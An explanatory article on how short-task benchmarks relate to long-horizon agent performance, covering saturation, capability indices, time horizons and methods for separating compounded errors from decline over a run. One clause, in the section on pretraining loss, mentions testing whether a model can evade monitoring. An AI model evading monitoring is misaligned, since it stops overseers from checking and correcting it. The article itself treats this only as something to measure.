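# What short benchmarks miss about long, multi-step work by language models, and how to measure it

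## Short benchmarks, agents and what "long" means

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a large body of writing. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most well-known benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, but people now also give models work that goes on for hours. *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the payments company Stripe credited Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, with a migration across 50 million lines of code in a single day. To find out whether a model could do the same for them, people need a different kind of test, or at least a good reason to trust a short one.

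### How a short benchmark works

The classic example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, many of them from practice papers for professional exams. To test OpenAI's GPT-3, the researchers gave it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, then a new question with four options and the word "Answer:". They took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, and checked it against a key. The model's answer to one question has no effect on the next, and the score is the share of answers that are correct. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of roughly 90% for experts.

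GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, works the same way. One question, shown on the UK government's documentation page *GPQA*, describes two energy levels and asks which of four possible differences between them would let a physicist tell them apart. Most testers use GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that are hardest to answer without expertise. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on software for running many benchmarks in one format, reports that experts score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%. Grading is so mechanical that the research group Epoch AI gives no points for a reply that lacks the prescribed form, so a model that gives the right answers in the wrong format can score below random guessing.

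Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the harder successor. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, and the organisers sent human reviewers only the questions that the leading models of the time had failed. About a quarter of the 2,500 public questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short exact answer, which a second language model compares with the key so that a fraction and its decimal count as the same.

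Researchers relied on tests like these because they were cheap and quick to run, and their scoring left little room for dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard metric. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished all of GPQA Diamond in about two minutes, according to the UK page, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70.

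All three are short-task benchmarks, which consist of many separate items. A model can solve each item in one response or a few minutes of work, and the result can be checked.

### Saturation

Scores on a fixed test can only rise so far. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces MMLU from GPT-3's 43.9% through 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest model cannot get much above 93%. Once every leading model scored between 88% and 93%, the differences could be random noise, and companies stopped reporting the figure. (Silence alone proves little. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a developer may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for reasons of marketing.)

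A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models be statistically alike and that their scores be close to the highest observed. If the top models only tie, possibly at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

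They also turned the idea into a number, the saturation index, which is exp(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would make it vary. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed that model at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and five other models between 92.6% and 95.3%. The fifth-best score is 93.7%, and the formula gives an index of 0.93, in the range that Akhtar and colleagues label very high.

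That label is somewhat doubtful because it depends on how the noise is calculated. To stop huge tests from dominating their comparison, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, which for GPQA means 14 instead of 198. With all 198, GPQA's index falls to 0.34, which counts as "moderate". In their own check, the order of benchmarks hardly changes between the two settings, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same band. The practical answer for someone choosing a model is the same either way, because even with all 198 questions the 2.3-point gap is about one standard error. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 94.1% for its Claude Mythos 5, called GPQA Diamond saturated and announced that it would stop publishing the score for future models.

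Across 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found 29 with high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions less so. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so that finding is weak. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation can be good news, because near-top scores on a valid test can show that models have mastered the skill.

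The usual response to a saturated benchmark is a harder one, but scores on that rise too. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE around its launch, and by September 2026 OpenAI's table listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools. Another approach is to study the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did on an item, which a score reduces to right or wrong. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only the new models' correct solutions to them. A language model judge compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to estimate how well each new model would do on harder items. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every new model matched the average older one. The method is not yet dependable, because in four of ten earlier test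 periods in mathematics and science it did no better than that assumption.

### What an agent is

An agent is a language model connected to tools. It acts, sees the result and acts again until it stops. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, controls what the model reads and runs the loop.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong total. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that edits files. The model replies with a command that starts the shop's automated tests. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the record. One test has failed because the program returned 100 where the test expected 120. This output is the observation, and it completes the first loop. The harness sends the record back,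 and the model requests the file that calculates totals. A few loops later, the model edits the line that leaves out the tax and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then replies with a message that contains no command, which ends the run. A limit on time or money may end the run sooner.

A score measures the model and its harness together, because the harness determines what the model can see and do. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) count the prompt, tools, memory and execution framework as parts of the agent, along with the model. Buntz gives the example of Claude Opus 4.8, whose score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 after Anthropic switched to another harness.

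The record grows with every loop, but a model can read only a limited amount. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Claude Mythos 5 has a context window of a million tokens, yet Anthropic allowed it ten million when testing it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The harness made this possible through compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. In this test, it did so once the history reached 200,000 tokens. Summaries lose information, and OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed. In its coding agent, Codex, it has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes and search the earlier text.

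A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. An agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers report a pass rate, the share of tasks or runs that meet the benchmark's standard for success.

### Five meanings of "long"

A task that takes many loops looks long, but Peng and colleagues separate five quantities that people mix up under that word:

- the smallest number of actions that the task requires;
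- the number of stages that someone could check separately;
- the depth of dependence, meaning how many stages lie on the longest chain in which each builds on the one before;
- the duration of the agent's run;
- the amount of earlier history that the model has in view.

Two cases from their paper show how much these can differ. In one, an agent has to make a hundred independent renames in a codebase. In the other, it has to make a change across the schema (the definition of what a database holds), the storage code, the interface and the client.

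The following invented example of the second case will also be useful for judging the longer tests. A company sells invoicing software whose 600,000 lines of code assume that every amount is in dollars. Customers abroad want invoices in their own currency, and the team must judge whether an agent can make the change with nobody looking at the work until the agent declares it done. The work has four stages. The agent must first alter the database schema so that it can hold a currency. It must then rewrite the storage code that saves and loads invoices, and convert the old records. Next, it must change the interface through which other programs request invoices so that it returns the currency along with the amount. Finally, it must update the client, the web page that customers see, to display the currency. An engineer who knows the code would need about two days.

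| | A hundred renames | The currency change |
|---|---|---|
| Actions required | One, if a single script makes them all | Several dozen |
| Checkable stages | 100 | 4 |
| Depth of dependence | 1 | 4 |
| Duration of the run | Minutes with a script, hours file by file | Hours |
| History in view | Little with a script, a great deal file by file | A great deal |

The entries are illustrative, but real tasks show a similar pattern. The renames have 25 times as many stages but the minimum possible depth, since a mistake in the fortieth rename doesn't affect the forty-first. Duration and history depth depend largely on how the agent works, so an agent that repeats the same failing command forty times turns a short task into a long run. HORIZON, another benchmark that Peng and colleagues point to, avoids this problem by counting the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. The count requires an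 expert's solution or a formal description of the task, and often neither exists.

The number of stages and the depth of a task also depend on how someone divides it. If the team had listed the conversion of old records as its own stage, the currency change would have five stages. Whoever publishes a test needs to state the division and keep to it. Human working time, which the time horizon is based on, does not replace these counts, because two tasks that each take a person two days can differ in every row of the table. A lower pass rate on longer tasks also does not show that length itself caused the failures, since more stages give ordinary errors more chances to compound.

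A long-horizon task is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones and which takes many actions, hours of work or millions of tokens. The currency change qualifies, but the hundred renames do not, however long the agent takes, because they don't depend on one another.

### What a short item leaves out

Giving a model tools does not by itself turn a short benchmark item into a long task. Anthropic also ran HLE with web search and code execution and allowed up to a million tokens, so each question could lead to a long run. But each item was still a self-contained question with one answer to check. Humanity's Last Exam states that high accuracy on HLE would not alone suggest that a model can do autonomous research.

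The currency change requires abilities that no such item calls for. One is tracking a changing state. At about ten tokens per line, the code is some six million tokens long, far more than a million-token window holds, and after the first stage parts of it no longer match what the agent read an hour earlier. Another is memory across sessions. If the agent decides on the first day to leave old invoices in dollars, it has to retain the reason through every compaction and into the next day's session.

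The agent also has to fix its own mistakes. Suppose it stores the currency with the customer instead of with each invoice. The checks on the schema and the storage code may well pass. The fault appears only at the client, when someone tests a customer who has switched from dollars to euros and finds that the old invoices have changed currency too. To repair it, the agent has to trace a wrong symbol on a web page to a choice it made three stages earlier, then undo work that had already passed its tests. An MMLU question ends when the model picks a letter, so the model never has to go back and repair earlier work.

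The agent must also decide when the work is finished. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often tied to other tasks, and that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing at all. For example, those 600,000 lines may include a monthly report that adds up all the invoices. The instructions don't mention the report and none of the four stages covers it, but after the change it would give wrong totals because it would add euros to dollars.

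## What a score on short tests predicts about longer work

A short test that measures none of these abilities can still predict them if the models that do best on it also do best on long work, and often they do. Short tests also have practical advantages that are hard to match with long ones, so dismissing them requires a good argument.

### The advantage in precision

The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If the same model completes 30% of 20 long tasks, the standard error is 10.2 points, so its true completion rate could plausibly be as low as 10% or as high as 50%.

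Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores contain error. On the 500 questions, a gap of about five points would be hard to put down to chance. On the 20 tasks, where the first model completed six, a second model would have to complete 12 for the gap to be as hard to put down to chance. Getting the error down to 1.8 points would take more than 650 long tasks. If each were as big as the currency change, writing all the reference solutions would take one engineer five years.

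A small standard error means only that repeating the test would give a similar score, not that the score is related to how well the model does on two-day jobs.

### One index for many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that short tests can predict performance on longer work. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlated only slightly more than benchmarks in different categories (0.79 against 0.68). This suggests that a single number could summarise most of a model's scores.

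The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from almost nothing to almost perfect over a narrow range of capability.

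Ho and colleagues estimated these values by having a program search for the ones whose predictions came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If an old model has scores on MMLU and GPQA, and a new one has scores on GPQA and HLE, the program can use GPQA, the test they share, to place both models and all three tests on one scale.

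Epoch AI builds the current index from 41 benchmarks and leaves out models with scores on fewer than four of them. It chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Along with short questions, the index includes some agent benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software.

### From index points to hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which researchers expect the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, estimates time horizons by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve to an agent's results.

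Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation in horizons that the line accounts for, was 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75 with only 198 multiple-choice questions, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified resembles METR's software tasks far more than GPQA does, but its R² was negative, meaning that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. Each of these figures is weak evidence on its own because there were so few models per benchmark.

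The line also shows how large a gain in C corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Its equation is horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), so the horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.19. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the release, and GPT-5 at 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the current index, so a doubling corresponds to roughly 4.5 to 5.5 points. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a five-point gain "appeared to roughly correspond" to a doubling, but it doesn't state a success rate. In November 2026, Naam gave the same five points for the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, but warned against the conversion because it produced horizons 33 to 41 times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

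Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an R² above 0.99 between that version and the 50% horizon, and forecast that Claude Opus 4.7 would reach 18.8 hours at 50% and 2.6 hours at 80%. The sequel, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, had to recalculate the relationship because Anthropic had switched from 25 evaluations to 11 and the older models' values had moved slightly.

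In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used the index to show the limits of pretraining loss, a still cheaper measure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to write code or act as an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies slow down at agreed limits based partly on this measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so the weaker model would have reached a limit on loss first. Kaplan did not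 want to rely on an index alone either, and proposed combining it with other checks, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and outside auditors based at the companies.

### Models years apart and models weeks apart

Much of the correlation between short-test scores and time horizons arises because newer models do better on both. METR's measurements cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Similarly, spelling scores would predict physics marks very well among pupils aged six to eighteen, but much less well within one class.

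Suppose the models' horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings. An R² of 0.85 leaves √0.15, or 39%, of that spread unexplained, which is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2 in either direction. That error hardly matters when comparing a model with a one-minute horizon to one with a four-hour horizon, but it may be larger than the whole difference between two models from the same month.

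A case from late 2025 supports this. Epoch AI used the index to forecast METR horizons for three models released within weeks of each other, and the news site Aigazine reported the results and an R² of 0.92. The measured values are METR's 50% horizons as of March 2026.

| Model | Forecast from the index | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
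| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

Every forecast was off by less than a factor of two, which is respectable for a method that covers tasks lasting from seconds to hours. But the model with the longest forecast had the shortest measured horizon, so a buyer who used the index to choose among these three would have picked the wrong one. METR's measurements are also noisy, which may explain some of the error.

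Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, weaker pattern in benchmark results that may explain why Opus 4.5 beat its forecast. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and, it seems, at mathematics, a profile that Ho and colleagues describe as common among Claude models. A single index of general capability leaves this pattern out because the two are separate by construction, but the pattern may be what matters most to someone who wants an agent to work alone for hours.

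### Rankings that change with the length of the task

A more direct check is to give the same models short and long tasks of the same kinds. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. They ran each of ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) three times on every task. The table shows the pass rates on the shortest and longest tasks, with a simple harness that only runs the loop.

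| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% |

Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B differ by about one point on the short tasks and by 20 on the very long ones, far more than chance would explain. They are a clearer example than GLM-4.5 Air, the model Khanal and colleagues point to, which falls from first place to fourth. GLM-4.5 Air's lead on the short tasks is one point, with a margin of error of four, and a second table in the same paper already ranks it fourth on short tasks. It was level with three other models on short tasks but ended up 13 to 16 points behind them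 on very long ones.

In the table, the top four models by short score stay in the top four on the longer tasks, the middle four stay in the middle, and the bottom two stay at the bottom. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.80, a little above Epoch's median for pairs of benchmarks. Within the groups the correlation disappears, and the middle four finish in nearly the reverse of their short-task order.

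The type of work mattered as well as its length. On tasks of half an hour or more, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68.2% of the web research but 12.1% of the software engineering, so its overall pass rate on long tasks, 44.6%, was a poor guide to either. Khanal and colleagues also measured length by how long a task takes a person, which can mislead. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, and performance on documents barely fell as tasks got longer, while performance on software roughly halved. They tested no proprietary models, and those they tested are well behind the best of December 2026, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

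Saturation makes the problem worse, because small differences near the top of a short test can become large on longer tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and another 99.5%, and every step succeeds or fails independently. On eight-step tasks they pass 99.2% and 96.1% of the time, a gap that a test of GPQA Diamond's size could easily miss. On 200-step tasks they pass 82% and 37% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026), a study of nine models and 10,664 runs, concludes that a pass at a benchmark's usual length "tells you almost nothing about what happens twenty steps further out". That is too strong if the tester has results at several lengths, because fitting a curve to them can give a warning, as the paper also points out.

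### How much better is a better score?

Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show this. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

The index has regular units, which seem to avoid this problem, but the units come from the logistic curve in Ho and colleagues' equation. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that this changes little in the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the plain ranking of the models. A more serious problem is that the equation assumes every benchmark follows a curve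 of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the data can rank the models but can't determine the distances between them.

Benchmarks also change along with the models, because designers want tests that distinguish between current models. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Lewis thinks that both findings may reflect the same flaw in measurement, in which case their agreement would not confirm that progress sped up. Epoch AI is more optimistic about its scale. It says that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate.

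The argument only slightly weakens the link between points and hours, because that link is a pattern in data, and anyone who stretched the scale could fit the line again. Extending the line to models beyond the data is much riskier, because the forecast then depends on the shape of the scale. A buyer also can't use a five-point lead to work out how many invoices will be processed correctly.

### When a short score is enough

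A score on short tests is enough when the work consists of short, independent pieces. For the hundred renames, the team can learn most of what it needs from a pass rate on similar small edits. A short-test score is also enough to rule out weak candidates from a long list. In Khanal and colleagues' results, neither of the models that scored below 60% on short tasks reached 10% on the very long ones. With the index, a sensible minimum lead for ruling out the weaker model is ten points, or about two doublings. In the late-2025 forecasts, the forecast gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 1.3 doublings, or nearly seven points. Three models are too few to support a firm rule, so a bigger margin is safer.

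Several signs show that a short score will not do:

- The candidates came out within a few months of each other, and their scores differ by less than two standard errors or ten index points.
- All of them score near the top of the short test.
- A candidate is much stronger in one kind of work than in another, and the index averages the two.
- Later steps of the job depend on earlier ones, as in the currency change.
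- The decision turns on an amount, such as how many jobs will succeed or how long an agent can work without a check.

Most of these apply to the team with the invoicing software, so it should give its two or three finalists long tasks from its own codebase. Twenty tasks are too few to distinguish models whose success rates differ by ten points, but they would very probably be enough to identify a model that, like Llama 3.3 70B, passes three-quarters of short software tasks and completes 12% of long ones.

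## Telling accumulated errors apart from decline over a long run

Suppose the team gives one finalist the currency change, and the agent completes it in 10% of runs but succeeds 80% of the time on any one of the four stages alone. Because all four stages have to succeed, the agent would fail most runs even if it were as good at the last stage as at the first. Failing most runs therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent gets worse as the work goes on.

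### How ordinary errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For four steps at 80% each, that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The same formula gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an 80% chance of finishing a task of 23 steps, and less than a 50% chance at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, its chance doesn't drop below 50% until 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on them.

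The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent and that a single error is fatal. (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reads METR's time horizons in a similar way, as the result of a constant failure rate, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the horizon curves alone cannot settle whether the rate is constant.)

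Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a longer task may have a lower pass rate. First, errors compound because more stages have to succeed. Second, the longer task may contain harder stages. Third, the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder, because the record has grown, the files have changed or an old mistake is still there. (Researchers call harm from the growing text itself context rot.) Only the third is a decline over the run, and a pass rate for the whole task cannot distinguish it from the other two.

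### The product baseline and the horizon residual

To isolate that decline, Peng and colleagues proposed a procedure in July 2026. For the currency change, it would go like this:

1. Divide the task into stages, each with a condition that a test can check, such as "every old invoice loads with a currency". A stage defined as "the next ten commands" would not do.
2. Write down a checkpoint for each stage. This fixes the state of the files, the history that the agent can see, what the instructions reveal and how much time and money the agent may use.
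3. Start the same agent, with the same harness, from each checkpoint many times. The pass rate at stage i is qᵢ, the chance of passing that stage when all the earlier ones are complete.
4. Multiply the pass rates. The result is the product baseline, P(expected). The team should calculate it before running the whole task, so that nobody can adjust the stages to fit the outcome.
5. Run the whole task from start to finish many times. The share of runs that succeed is P(observed).
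6. Calculate the horizon residual, ln(P(expected) / P(observed)).

Peng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for four repairs, and the same numbers fit the currency change. Each stage has a pass rate of 80%, so the product baseline is 41%. If the agent completes 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The agent then succeeds about a quarter as often as its pass rates on the separate stages would predict, since e^1.41 is about 4.1. Compounding explains the fall from 80% to 41% but not the further fall to 10%.

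A residual near zero means that the full runs went about as well as predicted. A negative one means that they went better.

### Where the gap appears and how certain it is

If the team can also check each stage during the full runs, it can split the residual into one term per stage. Let rᵢ be the pass rate at stage i in full runs, among runs that passed every earlier stage. The residual is then the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over all stages. Peng and colleagues use terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which imply the following rates.

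| Stage | From a clean checkpoint | In full runs | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 80% | 66% | 0.2 |
| Storage code | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Interface | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Client | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The gap is largest at the interface, so the team should look there first. But a problem that appears at one stage can come from another, for example if the agent stored the currency in the wrong place.

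The uncertainty is larger than the neat figures suggest. With mᵢ runs from checkpoint i and m₀ full runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P(observed))/(m₀P(observed))

With 20 runs of each kind, the four checkpoints contribute 0.05 to the variance and the full runs 0.45. The standard error is √0.5, or 0.71, and the 95% interval on the log scale goes from about 0 to 2.8, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 16. With 100 full runs, the standard error falls to 0.37 and the interval covers factors of about 2 to 8. Extra runs should therefore go to the whole task first, although full runs cost the most. They are especially useful for estimating the term for the client, because only 14 of every 100 full runs get that far.

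The formula treats all runs as independent, but results on the same task are usually correlated. Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over whole tasks, which draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the residual each time and reports the spread. They also say that the formula understates the variance because checkpoint results and full runs on the same task tend to rise and fall together. That correlation would make the formula overstate the variance, since the residual is a difference between two logarithms. Correlation among the stages makes it understate the variance, so the bootstrap is still the safer choice.

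### Agents that inherit their own work

Peng and colleagues found no study that carried out the whole procedure, but several include its most important comparison, between clean checkpoints and continuous work.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs form 100 chains, in which later bugs involve code that earlier fixes changed. In one mode, the agent started each bug from a codebase with correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In another, it started from the codebase its own earlier fixes had produced. The average pass rate per bug was 58.9% when the agent started from the correct fixes and 36.5% when it started from its own.

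Adding bugs to a chain does not in itself lower the average per bug, so pⁿ compounding cannot explain the gap. The later bugs were not harder either, as shown by the results by position for the chains of three bugs, averaged over three ways of managing the agent's context.

| Model and starting state | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct state | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own state | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
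| Claude Opus 4.7, correct state | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own state | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct state | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, its own state | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

Jin and colleagues also counted 663 failures on later bugs in the simplest configuration. In 318 of them (48%), the same system had solved the same bug when it started from the correct state. Some of these must be luck, since an agent that solves a bug half the time will sometimes pass in one mode and fail in the other. Where they could trace the problem to a single shared file, the agent's earlier fix had usually done too little, and such omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named, and a later fix failed because it needed the other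 three.

The decline matters less to someone who needs every bug fixed, because the share of chains solved in full fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. This is probably because most of the harm to later stages comes from earlier fixes that failed, and those chains could no longer be solved in full anyway. With 20.0% as the prediction, the horizon residual is only 0.16. The residual measures only complete success, so it can miss a decline that mostly follows an earlier failure. A team that would accept three stages out of four should therefore also look at the pass rates per stage.

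*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with larger pieces of work. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and tested 12 models. When agents started each milestone from a correct codebase, scores were above 80%. When they built on their own code throughout, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the first setting and 21.1% in the second.

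Each score combines recall, the share of the required new tests that now pass, with precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements. Because the scores are not pass rates, multiplying them would not give a product baseline. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of fully completed milestones in continuous work, at 13.37%. A single mistake that breaks old tests can also lower the score sharply. An average milestone has 17 new tests to pass and more than 6,000 old ones that must keep passing. If an agent builds everything a milestone asks for but 100 old tests fail, it scores about 26%.

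Still, the two components suggest that the agents could build new features but broke old ones and did not repair them. Recall kept rising almost in a straight line as the work went on, while precision levelled off. The long history also helped in the middle of a project, when the agents typically needed fewer turns per milestone than agents starting fresh because they already knew the code. The extra effort came towards the end, when the errors had piled up.

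### Mistakes in the record

In ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, the agent's mistakes were in the code. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in the conversation alone can do harm. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3 32B, the best of the small open models they tried first, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

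To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An update counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is an effect of length. Much larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The history was the same length each time, so the errors must have caused this drop.

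The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most agents in late 2026 use models of this kind, so the effect may now be small in practice. Sinha and colleagues did find signs of it in more realistic agent tests, but they say that doing well on their adding task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

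### Reading the failures

Another way to look for causes is to read the records of failed runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using HORIZON, their benchmark of tasks with controlled length. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining independent tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

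Pass rates mostly held up for small extensions and then fell sharply. If errors were only compounding, each added stage would reduce the pass rate by the same proportion, so this pattern suggests that something else is involved. It does not prove that, because harder stages could produce the same curve, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the added stages separately.

They sorted the failures into seven categories, and one run can belong to several:

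- Environment: the agent misses a change or an error, such as a command that the system refused.
- Instruction: it misreads part of the request.
- False assumption: it takes for granted that, say, every database table has a certain column.
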